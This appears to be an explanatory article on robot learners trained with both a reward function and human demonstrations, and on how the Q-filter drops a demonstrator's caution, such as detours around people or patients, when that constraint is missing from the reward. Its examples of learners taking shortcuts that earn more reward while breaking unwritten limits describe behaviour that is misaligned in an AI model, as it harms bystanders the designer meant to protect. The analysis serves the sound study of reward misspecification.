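# Demonstrations that carry constraints missing from the reward function

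## Learners that use both a reward function and demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the machine shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Imitation learning trains a machine on recordings of a person doing the task. Many systems, especially robots, now learn from both a reward function and demonstrations at once. The two are mostly consistent, since the designer chose both to produce the same result. They differ when the person respects a limit that the designer never wrote into the reward function.

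Suppose a robot carries trays across a crowded room. A person steers it through the job a few dozen times, always going the long way, along the wall, because the direct route would interrupt people's conversations and could spill hot soup on someone. The reward depends only on how quickly the robot arrives. After training on both, the robot has learned a lot from the person, such as how to hold the tray level and get through the doorway, but it has also learned that the direct route earns more reward. If its training rule lets it stop copying the person wherever copying lowers its reward, the detour will be the first behavior it drops.

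In *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation*, Katyal, Gao and colleagues (2020) simulated this contrast. Their robot had to cross a circle four metres in radius while pedestrians, some of them in groups, crossed it too. Its reward function had five terms: progress towards the goal, a bonus for arrival, and penalties for crowding a pedestrian, hitting one, and entering the space that a group occupies. An older policy called SARL, which takes no account of groups, cut between people who were walking together. The group-aware robot went round them and took longer to arrive, though it moved at about the same speed. SARL's training also began with an imitation phase that Katyal and colleagues dropped, so the group penalty may not explain the whole difference. But the other four terms do allow a robot to pass between two friends walking two metres apart, because they don't penalise it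 for being near a pedestrian if it stays more than 0.8 metres from the person's centre.

Nobody demonstrated the detour in that experiment. Katyal and colleagues thought of the limit themselves and wrote it down, whereas the tray robot's limit is shown only in the person's driving.

The *specified reward* is the reward function that the designer wrote and the learner trains on. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, including any limits that the specified reward omits. A *missing constraint* is one of these omitted limits that the demonstrator respects. A *shortcut* is behaviour that earns more specified reward than the demonstration by breaking a missing constraint.

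Even a careful designer can leave a constraint out of a reward function. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) explains this with a formal account in which a person thinks a reward function is sufficient if every policy they believe it could produce would meet their expectations. That belief depends on how the person understands the task, and the robot may have options that this understanding leaves out. For example, a designer who has never seen a waiter barge through a conversation is unlikely to think of penalising a robot for it.

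### Reward, value and cost

The standard framework, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues set it out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), starts from a state (where things are), an action (what the robot does) and a policy, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. Write $s$ for the state, $a$ for the action and $\pi$ for the policy. After each action the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and the learner receives a reward $r$. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with each one shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

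$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting penalizes the tray robot's detours even when the reward function doesn't mention speed. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an arrival 20 steps ahead is worth 0.67 now, and an arrival 30 steps ahead is worth 0.55.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

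$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in the next state. Value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so a learner can estimate long-run value from single steps without waiting for the task to end. Only $r$ enters the equation, and $r$ is the specified reward. If walking through a conversation makes no difference to $r$, then the Q-value reflects only the time it saves.

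Many robot learners use two neural networks. The *critic* estimates Q-values. For each recorded step, it computes $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$ using its current estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for $(s,a)$ towards that value. The *actor* is the policy, and training adjusts its action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate, so the reward affects the actor only through the critic.

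A designer who does know the limit can keep it separate from the reward. A *cost* $c(s,a)$ is a second number, which measures how far a behaviour breaks a constraint. The constrained decision problem (formally, a constrained Markov decision process) is then to find the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the formulation to Altman's work of 1999 and gives the usual method of solution. That method puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost, maximises $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$, and raises the price for as long as the policy overspends. Give the straight line across the room a cost of 1 and the detour a cost of 0. On the figures above, the detour wins once $\lambda$ passes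 about 0.12, which is the gap between the two returns.

The limit applies to an average, so it does not rule out individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process whose temperature must stay under a maximum. With $d = 0.1$, a tray robot could barge through on one trip in ten and still comply. Setting $d$ to zero rules this out. A larger difficulty is that someone has to write $c$. Nobody has done so for a missing constraint, so the constrained problem reduces to plain reward maximisation.

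### What demonstrations add, and why designers keep the reward

A demonstration records the states a person met and the actions they took. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning on this record to train a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. A common loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the person's, $\|\pi(s) - a\|^2$, over the recorded pairs. Because cloning doesn't use a reward function, the policy can learn constraints that nobody wrote down.

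In *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) had four people steer two robots considerately around a university campus for 8.7 hours. The recordings include 38 labeled cases of a robot passing a group in conversation. Fourteen participants then met a robot running a policy cloned from this data and rated how considerate it was of them. The average was 4.39 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for a standard planner. The planner was an easy baseline to beat because nobody had designed it to be courteous, but the cloned policy had no hand-written courtesy term either.

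In cloning, small errors carry the robot into states the person never visited, where it has no example to follow and makes further errors. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. More data helps but takes time to collect. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained imitation policies on five manipulation tasks with a real robot arm. Success rates ranged from 28 to 70 per cent after 20 demonstrations and from 60 to 92 per cent after 100, and collecting the 100 took between half an hour and an hour for each type of task. Even a perfect clone would only do the job as well as the person did, repeating the same mistakes.

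Designers of robot tasks often prefer a *sparse* reward, which is given only when the task is complete, because it is easy to state and less likely to leave the learner stuck on behaviour that only partly completes the task. But a robot that learns from this reward alone and moves at random will almost never complete the task, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, measured both failures on one task, stacking blocks with a simulated arm. They used 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and a reward given only when every block was in place. The table gives median success rates.

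| Training method | 2 blocks | 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning only | 65% | 1% |
| Cloning first, then reward | 65% | 1% |
| Both throughout | 99% | 99% |

The reward-only learner even had help from hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved. Cloning first and then switching to reward did no better than cloning alone, because the critic was untrained at the switch and the first round of updates ruined the actor's competent policy.

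Training worked when the learner kept using the demonstrations throughout. A learner of this type stores each step it takes (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Nair and colleagues added a second buffer for demonstrated steps and sampled 128 of them, along with 1,024 of the robot's own steps, for every update. They also added the cloning loss to the actor's objective, so that each update moved the actor both towards actions the critic scored highly and towards what the person had done.

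The demonstration buffer and the cloning loss do separate jobs. Demonstrated steps in the buffer give the critic more data about the specified reward, but they do not make the actor copy the demonstrator. The actor learns whatever else the person was doing, including going round the diners, through the cloning loss. Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss but kept the buffer on a four-block task that gave reward for each block in place. The learner put up one more block and stopped, because a further attempt might knock down what it had already built.

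Later methods still combine demonstrations with a reward function. Res-HIL starts from 20 demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from a buffer of human-controlled steps. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the cloning loss, success on their easiest task fell from 100 to 20 per cent. But using both sources does not guarantee success. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a learner with two hours of demonstrations and a sparse success reward had a success rate of 3.3 per cent at inserting plugs into sockets.

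### When demonstration and reward disagree

The critic will eventually assign a lower value to the demonstrator's action than to the robot's. The designer can then assume either that the demonstrator acted suboptimally or that the reward function is incomplete.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lists limited skill, resource constraints and corrupted data among the reasons demonstrators fall short. Nair and colleagues' recordings include dropped blocks. They discarded more than half of the stacking demonstrations because the demonstrator had knocked the tower over when releasing a block, and only 7 of 100 demonstrations succeeded on a task of sliding a puck to a target. To avoid copying such mistakes, they applied the cloning loss only where the critic rated the demonstrator's action above the actor's, a rule they named the Q-filter. Gammelli and colleagues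 describe a simpler rule, which ranks whole demonstrations by return and trains on the best of them. Both rules use the specified reward to measure quality, so on the tray robot's data, ranking by return would favour the runs that came closest to the diners.

Rewards fall short as well, and a real robot has taken what looks very like a shortcut. In one task, Iavorskaia and colleagues had the robot fit a lid into an opening one edge first, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that learns the whole task from demonstrations, live human corrections and a reward, got the lid in on every trial by the end of training, but on 16 per cent of trials it pushed the lid straight through. It was also much the fastest method, taking about 2 seconds per successful run against 6 for Res-HIL, which put one edge in first every time. Iavorskaia and colleagues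 do not say whether the reward in training counted a push as a success, so it is unclear whether the reward encouraged pushing or HIL-SERL simply had not finished learning.

A designer who doubts the reward function can treat it as evidence about the intended objective, not as a full statement of it. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an earlier method that does this, called inverse reward design. The method starts from the observation that designers test a reward function in particular environments and adjust it until the behaviour there looks right, so the finished function can be trusted in those environments but less so elsewhere. On this view, the reward that a person gives up by taking the detour is a clue to an unwritten constraint.

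Their example of conflicting evidence is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but keeps choosing cake. A method that learns from her words may confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may just as confidently infer cake, and at least one of them is wrong. Perhaps she says toast to impress her friends, or she means it but is weak around cake. Multiplying the two bodies of evidence, as Bayes' rule suggests, does not help when the model behind one of them is mistaken, because every candidate reward then comes out improbable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the learner stay uncertain over a range of rewards and gather more information before doing anything irreversible.

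For the tray robot, the critic's Q-values cannot distinguish a demonstrator's mistake from a gap in the reward function. Dropping a block and detouring round a conversation both appear as actions with a lower Q-value than some alternative. The question of which explanation is right comes up throughout the subject, and a training rule implies an answer even if its designer has not considered it.

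## How constraints enter demonstrations but not reward functions

A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will drive straight into a vase in its way. A person paid by the box for the same work, under a contract that never mentions vases, will walk round it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) attributes the difference to influences outside the contract. The worker might have to pay for the vase, lose the job, or feel ashamed. These unwritten consequences affect the worker's route, so a recording of the work would contain the detour. The robot is guided only by its reward function, which gives a value of zero to whatever it leaves out.

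### Why reward functions have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply most of economists' explanations for incomplete contracts to reward functions. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and it takes time to foresee more of them and write code for each one. Some things that matter are hard to measure, or no known training method can learn from them. Designers also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to revise the reward later with better information.

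In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For ten of them, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, usually by writing to the authors. They then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

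It is easy to see how this happens. Suppose a reward function pays one point per metre and deducts 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway earns 400 points and the parked car earns none. Knox and colleagues also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function would favour leaving it parked. All nine tolerated more crashes per kilometre than they estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, and the strictest tolerated about 2,000 times as many. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

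Designers of driving rewards know that cars can crash, so these results mostly show bad weighting rather than omission. But omissions are common too. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward ought to measure, including obedience to the law, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Miles per collision, a standard safety measure, covers two of the eight. A reward for progress with no term for passengers' experience would not penalize violent acceleration.

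Testing catches some omissions. Inverse reward design assumes that designers adjust a reward until the behaviour in their tests looks right, and Knox and colleagues found this in all eight cases where the authors described their design process. Some constraints may still be missing because the tests never included situations where they applied, or because the learner was not yet skilled enough to exploit their absence.

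### How limits get into a recording

Someone demonstrating a task, such as driving a car, acts on everything they care about at once without having to list it. Sometimes the caution is deliberate, as when a driver slows down because a child is standing at the kerb. More often it is habit, and the driver could not say afterwards why they left so much room. People also follow limits set by law and custom, which they learn to apply early. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which very young children criticised players for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game the children had just learned.

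Constraints can also enter after demonstrations are recorded, when someone deletes the unwanted ones. Nair and colleagues, for example, discarded demonstrations in which a tower of blocks fell. Such a constraint comes from the person who selects the recordings. The demonstrators may have violated it often, but the remaining recordings would not show this.

A designer cannot tell from the actions alone which of these routes a limit took, but the route affects how seriously the designer should take the limit. For example, a person who learned to drive on snow may brake early on dry roads out of habit. A learner that copies this driver picks up a limit that nobody wants.

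### Hard safety limits

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use drugs called vasopressors to raise the patient's blood pressure. A typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and mortality rises at doses above about 0.75. Sudden changes in dose are also dangerous because they make blood pressure swing.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) compares doctors' recorded doses with those recommended by a policy trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method. The doctors' doses were above 0.75 in 2.3 per cent of cases, and the policy's in 7.4 per cent. The gap was much wider for sudden changes, with doses moving by more than 0.75 between consecutive time points in 2.5 per cent of cases for the doctors and 21 per cent for the policy.

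Fang and colleagues point out that a designer who set a fixed cap on the dose would ignore differences in what patients tolerate. They also found that doctors gave different doses to patients with the same current readings, depending on what had happened earlier in the treatment. So the limit the doctors respected depends on the patient's history, and a rule based only on the present state cannot express it. The limit also has exceptions, since the doctors occasionally crossed the 0.75 line, and they may have been right to do so for those patients.

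Doctors rarely made large jumps in dose, so the policy's critic had few examples of what follows one. Some of the excess may come from the critic's errors on these jumps, and the rest from a reward that failed to penalise them. Fang and colleagues' figures don't separate the two causes. The comparison is also limited because no patient received the policy's doses.

### Courtesy and convention

Courtesy is harder to write down than a dose, because the polite action depends on what the other person is doing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied it with a computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that cross. Each can speed up, slow down or hold steady. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second of changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The first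 to cross gains 50. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the car's player and 150 from the pedestrian's.

Ninety-six people played 3,456 of these games against one another anonymously. The scoring rule gives both players a reason to avoid a crash but doesn't specify which should give way. They had to work that out in about six seconds, without speaking.

Yang and colleagues sorted the games by the two players' combined score and looked for what separated the good ones from the bad. They describe three principles. Outcome predictability means that both players can tell early on how the game will end. To measure it, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the recorded games to predict the probability $p_i$ of each ending (pedestrian first, car first or collision) and computed the entropy of the prediction,

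$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when one ending is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. In the best games the entropy fell quickly. In games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

Yang and colleagues' second principle, value alignment, means one player claims priority and the other concedes it. They computed an angle for each player from the speeds and distances, ranging from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. The two angles added up to nearly 90° in the best games. The sum was lower when both players raced for the crossing and higher when both hung back. Advantage awareness means the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. When the start was even, the car tended to go first, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its smaller collision penalty.

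They then wrote the principles into a prompt for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to reproduce its decisions and had 24 new people play against the network. Together, the network and its human partner scored nearly four times what a network trained from a plain prompt achieved, and 43 per cent more than the average for two humans. The human partners averaged 68 points each, more than with any other version.

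Much of that improvement was possible without a theory of norms. Another version of the prompt told the model to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first. The norm-based network's combined score was only 12 per cent higher than this version's, so this version also scored higher than the human pairs, by about 28 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. Their evidence is a simulated tournament in which four networks cloned from the human players' decisions competed with the networks distilled from the language model. None of the clones matched the norm-based network. But that network had outscored human pairs, so a perfect copy of a human player might well have lost to it too. A fairer test would measure whether the clones coordinate as well as the people they copied, but no clone took part in the games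 with live players. The clones were also small networks of a single design, and a larger one might have learned more from the same games.

The recordings do contain the norms, since Yang and colleagues found them there. Even the norm-based prompt relied on the recordings, because it gave the language model a running entropy score from the network trained on the human games. The study supports the narrower claim that comparing good games with bad ones is a better way to extract norms from this data than cloning individual decisions with a small network, which works poorly.

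One of the four clones in the tournament had trained only on the best games, and it did worse than the other three. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because it never saw anyone recover from a bad start. This is the covariate shift problem again, and curation makes it worse by removing the states in which a learner most needs an example. Deleting the bad games would also have removed the contrast that the three principles came from.

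In another experiment, closer to the tray robot's situation, Yang and colleagues took a network cloned from human players and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Its estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15 when the reward covered only the task, but fell to about 0.05 when they added reward terms for the norms. The version trained on the task reward alone scored well, but the combined scores of it and its opponents were notably lower, so it gained largely at their expense.

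That fits the idea that training on an incomplete reward produces inconsiderate behaviour, but the version with norm terms also had twice the penalty on collision probability, so the difference can't be attributed to the norms alone. The reward-only version had a high collision probability throughout training, so the experiment also doesn't show reward training removing a courtesy that the network had already copied.

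### Side effects

A reward author has to write the most about side effects, because nearly everything in a room should stay as it is. AI researchers have known a version of this since the 1960s as the frame problem, which is that a full description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

A learner may be able to infer some of these constraints without recorded demonstrations. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that people have usually lived and worked in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, formalizes this inference.

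Call the person Alice. The algorithm assumes that her reward in a state $s$ is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists things such as the number of broken vases and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. It then needs a model of how Alice behaves for any given weights. Shah and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model, in which she chooses action $a$ at time $t$ with probability

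$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \exp\left(Q_t(s,a;\theta) - V_t(s;\theta)\right).$$

Here $Q_t$ is the value of the action under her own reward, and $V_t$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Alice chooses almost at random between actions of similar value, but if one action is much better than the rest, she nearly always takes it.

The robot sees only the state $s_0$ in which it starts work. For each candidate $\theta$, the algorithm adds up the probability of every history that could have ended there,

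$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta),$$

and it picks the weights that make $s_0$ most likely, allowing for a prior. Finally it adds these weights to those of the specified reward, with a factor $\lambda$ to set the balance, and the robot plans with the total.

As a simplified example, suppose that Alice would knock over the vase on one trip in ten if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. If she didn't care, the vase would survive 30 trips with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04. Finding it intact after 30 trips therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by about 24. If the robot had thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares rises from 50 to about 96 per cent. But if the vase were in a corner that she never passes, it would survive either way, and finding it intact would be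 no evidence of whether she cares.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, the specified reward only told the robot to reach a purple door, and a robot following it walked over the vase. The algorithm inferred a penalty for broken vases from the intact one, so the robot went around it. It also inferred a slight preference for carpets, because Alice's likely routes crossed them. Simpler methods that penalise any change to the room also protected the vase, but they failed in another gridworld where the robot had to use up a battery to keep a toy train running. The algorithm succeeded there because one battery was already missing and the train was still running, which suggested that Alice was willing to use batteries for it.

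The robot broke the vase when it was far from Alice's route, as the example predicts. It avoided the vase when the algorithm had less information and didn't know where Alice had started, because the algorithm then had to consider histories in which she would have passed the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out a deeper limit, which is that a method that looks for the results of human choices would miss preferences that are met without human effort, such as wanting the air to contain oxygen.

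The gridworld version also needs hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the environment works, and it sums over every possible history, which is infeasible in anything much larger than a grid. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a sample of histories instead. Its algorithm trains one network to predict the action that led to a given state and another to predict the state before it, and uses both to simulate backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards under its current estimate of the reward and adjusts that estimate until the two sets of histories match.

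This method learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg fairly well from a single snapshot of the pose, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The results for running were less convincing. Given ten snapshots of a cheetah running backwards, the method scored 7,917, while a simpler method that just rewarded similarity to the snapshots scored 12,829. Lindner and colleagues reproduced the earlier behaviour in the gridworlds using the hand-written features, but their larger simulations tested skills and not side effects, so the evidence that a robot can learn what to leave alone from an intact room still comes from small grids.

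They also warn against inferring too much from the state of a room. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to tidy it, and a robot that treats the mess as his preference will preserve it. Most rooms have several users, each of whom had to put up with what the others did, but the method assumes that one person arranged everything.

### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration contains evidence of a limit only if the limit changed what the person did. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) proves that even a learner that knows everything about the task except which states are forbidden can learn at most an outer shell of the forbidden region from safe demonstrations. If a person takes a detour, some state on the direct route is presumably off limits. But any path into the middle of the region also crosses its edge, and a forbidden edge is enough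 to explain the detour. This limitation hardly matters for a tray robot on wheels, which cannot reach the middle of a group of diners without crossing the edge, but it would matter for a drone that could come down on them from above.

Ordinary demonstrations may reveal even less, because people doing a job are not trying to illustrate its limits. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that a learner may therefore need a large number of demonstrations. If the room was empty whenever someone drove the tray robot across it, the recordings would contain no detours.

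People also can't demonstrate a limit they don't know about. Suppose the route along the wall crosses a floor panel that cracks under a fully loaded robot. A person who hasn't heard about the panel will drive the robot over it, and a robot that clones the driving will do the same. A designer who also gives the demonstrations can show constraints they forgot to write down, but usually not ones they never knew about. Custom is a partial exception, because people often follow a rule without knowing what it protects them from.

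Demonstrations can contain too many constraints as well as too few. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes skilled operators who perform a task inefficiently because the controls are awkward, something blocks their view, or their hands are less precise than the robot's. A robot that copies them learns restrictions that were never part of the intended objective. A detour forced by a clumsy joystick can look exactly the same in the recording as one the driver took out of courtesy.

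## How a value filter discards the demonstrated caution

Nair and colleagues designed the Q-filter in 2017 to stop a learner from copying a demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator is respecting a constraint missing from the reward function, the filter removes those precautions along with the mistakes.

### The Q-filter

For a batch of $N_D$ demonstrated steps, the filtered cloning loss is

$$L_{BC} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_D} \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \; \mathbb{1}\left[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\right].$$

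The squared distance is the ordinary cloning loss. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't, so each demonstrated step counts either in full or not at all. Training then moves the actor's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\lambda_1 \nabla_\theta J - \lambda_2 \nabla_\theta L_{BC},$$

where $J$ is the critic's average score for the actor's own actions.

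Nair and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.001 and $\lambda_2$ to 1/128, where 128 is the number of demonstrated steps in a batch. This effectively gave the average squared distance a weight of 1 and the average Q-value a weight of 0.001. The two quantities have different units, so the ratio of the weights doesn't show which had more influence, but cloning was more than a minor correction where it applied.

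The filter is meant to stop the cloning loss from tying the actor to the demonstrations throughout training, which would keep the actor from improving much on them. A designer could instead shrink $\lambda_2$ on a schedule, but would have to guess when the learner will overtake the demonstrator and apply that guess to every state. The filter needs no schedule because it switches the loss off separately at each state once the learner has found a better action there.

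The indicator compares the demonstrated action with the actor's current action. Suppose the actor has copied the demonstrator well and then drifts a little. If the critic scores the new action lower than the demonstrated one, the cloning loss switches on and pulls the actor back, but if the critic scores it higher, the loss stays off. Cloning therefore resists drift unless the drift raises the specified value.

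Nair and colleagues tested the filter by removing it. They trained each version five times on the three-block stacking task, which rewarded only a finished tower, and the learner without the filter learned more slowly. On taller towers, where each block in place earned some reward, the results were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that a more frequent reward makes the learner less dependent on the demonstrations, so flawed ones do less damage. Chance may also have affected the results, since they could do only two runs per method on towers of four and five blocks and one on towers of six.

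Nair and colleagues had already rejected the worst stacking demonstrations by hand, which also helped the filter. A person can use everything they know about the task to judge a demonstration, whereas the filter uses only the Q-values. The experiments were also unlikely to expose the problem, because a simulated table holding only blocks gives a demonstrator little reason for caution beyond what the reward already encourages.

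### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. It receives +10 on arrival and −1 for every step, with no discounting. From one junction, the direct route runs through a crowded ward and takes 4 steps, so its value is 10 − 4 = 6. The demonstrator always takes a corridor round the ward instead, which takes 8 steps and has a value of 2.

The reward function has no term for the patients. Suppose driving through the ward has an expected harm of 10 in the same units, perhaps because it carries a 5 per cent chance of a collision that the designer would count as 200. Under the intended objective, the ward route is then worth 6 − 10 = −4 and the detour is still worth 2.

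Early in training, the robot moves almost at random. If an attempt ends after 20 steps without a delivery, the robot's own action at the junction has a value of −20. Suppose the critic scores the demonstrated turn into the corridor at 2, the value of the whole detour (a simplification that matters later). Since 2 is more than −20, the cloning loss applies and the robot learns the detour. At this stage, the robot would look both competent and considerate to an observer.

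But the robot keeps exploring. In the experiments of Nair and colleagues, the learner took a completely random action on about one step in ten. Sooner or later the robot turns into the ward and gets through, and after enough such trips the critic scores that turn at 6. The $J$ term moves the actor towards the higher score. Once the actor chooses the ward at the junction, the filter compares the corridor's 2 with the ward's 6, the indicator falls to 0, and nothing in the training favours the corridor any more.

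Meanwhile, the robot's return has risen from 2 to 6. The training curve would look the same if the robot had merely dropped a clumsy habit, and Nair and colleagues consider it a strength that their method often outperforms the demonstrator.

### When an override is wrong

At any demonstrated state, let $\Delta R$ be the specified value of the learner's action minus that of the demonstrated action. Let $\Delta C$ be the extra cost of the learner's action that the reward function omits, in the same units. The filter allows an override whenever $\Delta R$ is positive. Under the intended objective, the learner's action is better only if $\Delta R$ is greater than $\Delta C$. An override is therefore wrong when

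$$0 < \Delta R < \Delta C.$$

At the hospital junction $\Delta R$ is 4 and $\Delta C$ is 10. The table varies the harm and leaves everything else alone.

| Omitted harm of the ward route | Intended value of ward route | Intended value of detour | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Makes no difference |
| 10 | −4 | 2 | Wrong |

The critic's scores are 6 and 2 in every row, so the filter does the same thing each time. If the harm is below 4, perhaps because the ward is nearly empty at that hour, the demonstrator was overcautious and the designer should be glad to lose the detour.

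The size of the gain also has no effect on the filter. A route that saved a tenth of a step would switch off the cloning loss as completely as one that saved four steps. For a given penalty missing from the reward, the overrides with the smallest gains are the most likely to be wrong.

This condition assumes that the designer would trade harm against speed at some rate. If the constraint is a hard limit, and no amount of time saved justifies a trip through the ward, then $\Delta C$ is effectively infinite and every override that breaks the limit is wrong.

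*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) contains a theorem with the same structure about a related method. A student policy drives a simulated car, and a teacher policy takes over when its own action is worth more than the student's by some margin $\varepsilon$, or when several critics disagree about the student's action. In the motivating case, a cautious teacher stays behind a slow car while the student tries to overtake. If the teacher stepped in whenever the two actions differed, the student could never pass, so the method compares values instead and lets the student overtake when overtaking has a high return.

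To cover safety, they subtract a cost $c$ with weight $\eta$ from the reward, so that the values come from $r - \eta c$. They then prove that

$$C(\pi_b) \le C(\pi_t) + \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\left[J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_t)\right].$$

Here $C$ is the expected total cost, $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_t$ is the teacher's policy, $\pi_b$ is the mixture of teacher and student that drives the car, and $\beta$ measures how much the teacher intervenes, from 0 to 1. With $\eta = 1$ and no margin, the car may incur one extra unit of cost for every unit of return it gains over the teacher, which restates the condition above. As $\eta$ shrinks, the bound allows more cost for each unit of return gained. A missing constraint corresponds to $\eta = 0$, where there is no bound.

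In their driving experiments, Xue and colleagues found that the value-based gate led to less crashing and lane departure during training than a gate based on matching actions. But a car that crashes or leaves the road is also likely to lose some of the distance reward and the arrival bonus, so even a reward function with no crash term would discourage crashing. A value gate can preserve caution that also increases the specified reward, but the detour round the ward gets no reward for sparing patients.

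### Which precautions lose their protection

The score of 2 for the demonstrated turn assumed that the robot would follow the corridor to the end. A critic trained in the usual way drops that assumption, because its target for a recorded step includes $Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\pi(s')$ is the learner's next action even when the step came from a demonstration. The critic's score therefore estimates the return if the robot takes the demonstrated action once and then follows its own policy.

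If the corridor has a side door two steps along, the robot can cut through the ward from there and arrive in four more steps. If the learner habitually uses that door, the critic scores the turn into the corridor at 10 − 6 = 4, the value of a trip that the demonstrator never made. The demonstrator also drove past the side door, but that later precaution adds nothing to the score at the junction.

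This can cause the filter to make mistakes even when the reward function is complete. Suppose the designer adds the missing penalty of 10 for any trip through the ward. The full detour now scores 2 and the direct route −4. But as long as the robot uses the side door, turning into the corridor leads to a longer trip through the ward, which scores −6. The filter therefore drops the demonstrated turn, even though the demonstrated route is the best one.

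With the penalty in place, further training corrects the error. At the side door, driving on scores 4 if the robot follows the corridor from there, and cutting through scores −4, so the cloning loss applies and the robot learns to drive past the door. Turning into the corridor then scores 2, more than −4, so the cloning loss also applies again at the junction. Without the penalty, further training doesn't correct the error, because cutting through at the side door scores 6 and driving on scores 4.

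The same effect complicates early training. A robot that moves at random would soon spoil the detour, so at first the demonstrated turn scores almost as badly as any other action. The demonstrated actions start to score noticeably better near the destination, where the learner has few steps left to make mistakes, and their advantage then spreads back along the route.

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the best action the constraint allows, and that training has gone perfectly, so the learner always takes the action with the highest specified value. Apart from ties, their actions differ only at steps where the constraint changes the best action. At those steps, the demonstrated action has a lower specified value than the learner's, so the filter switches off the cloning loss and the demonstrations no longer protect against violating the constraint. At all other steps, the learner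 already takes the demonstrated action, so the cloning loss has no effect.

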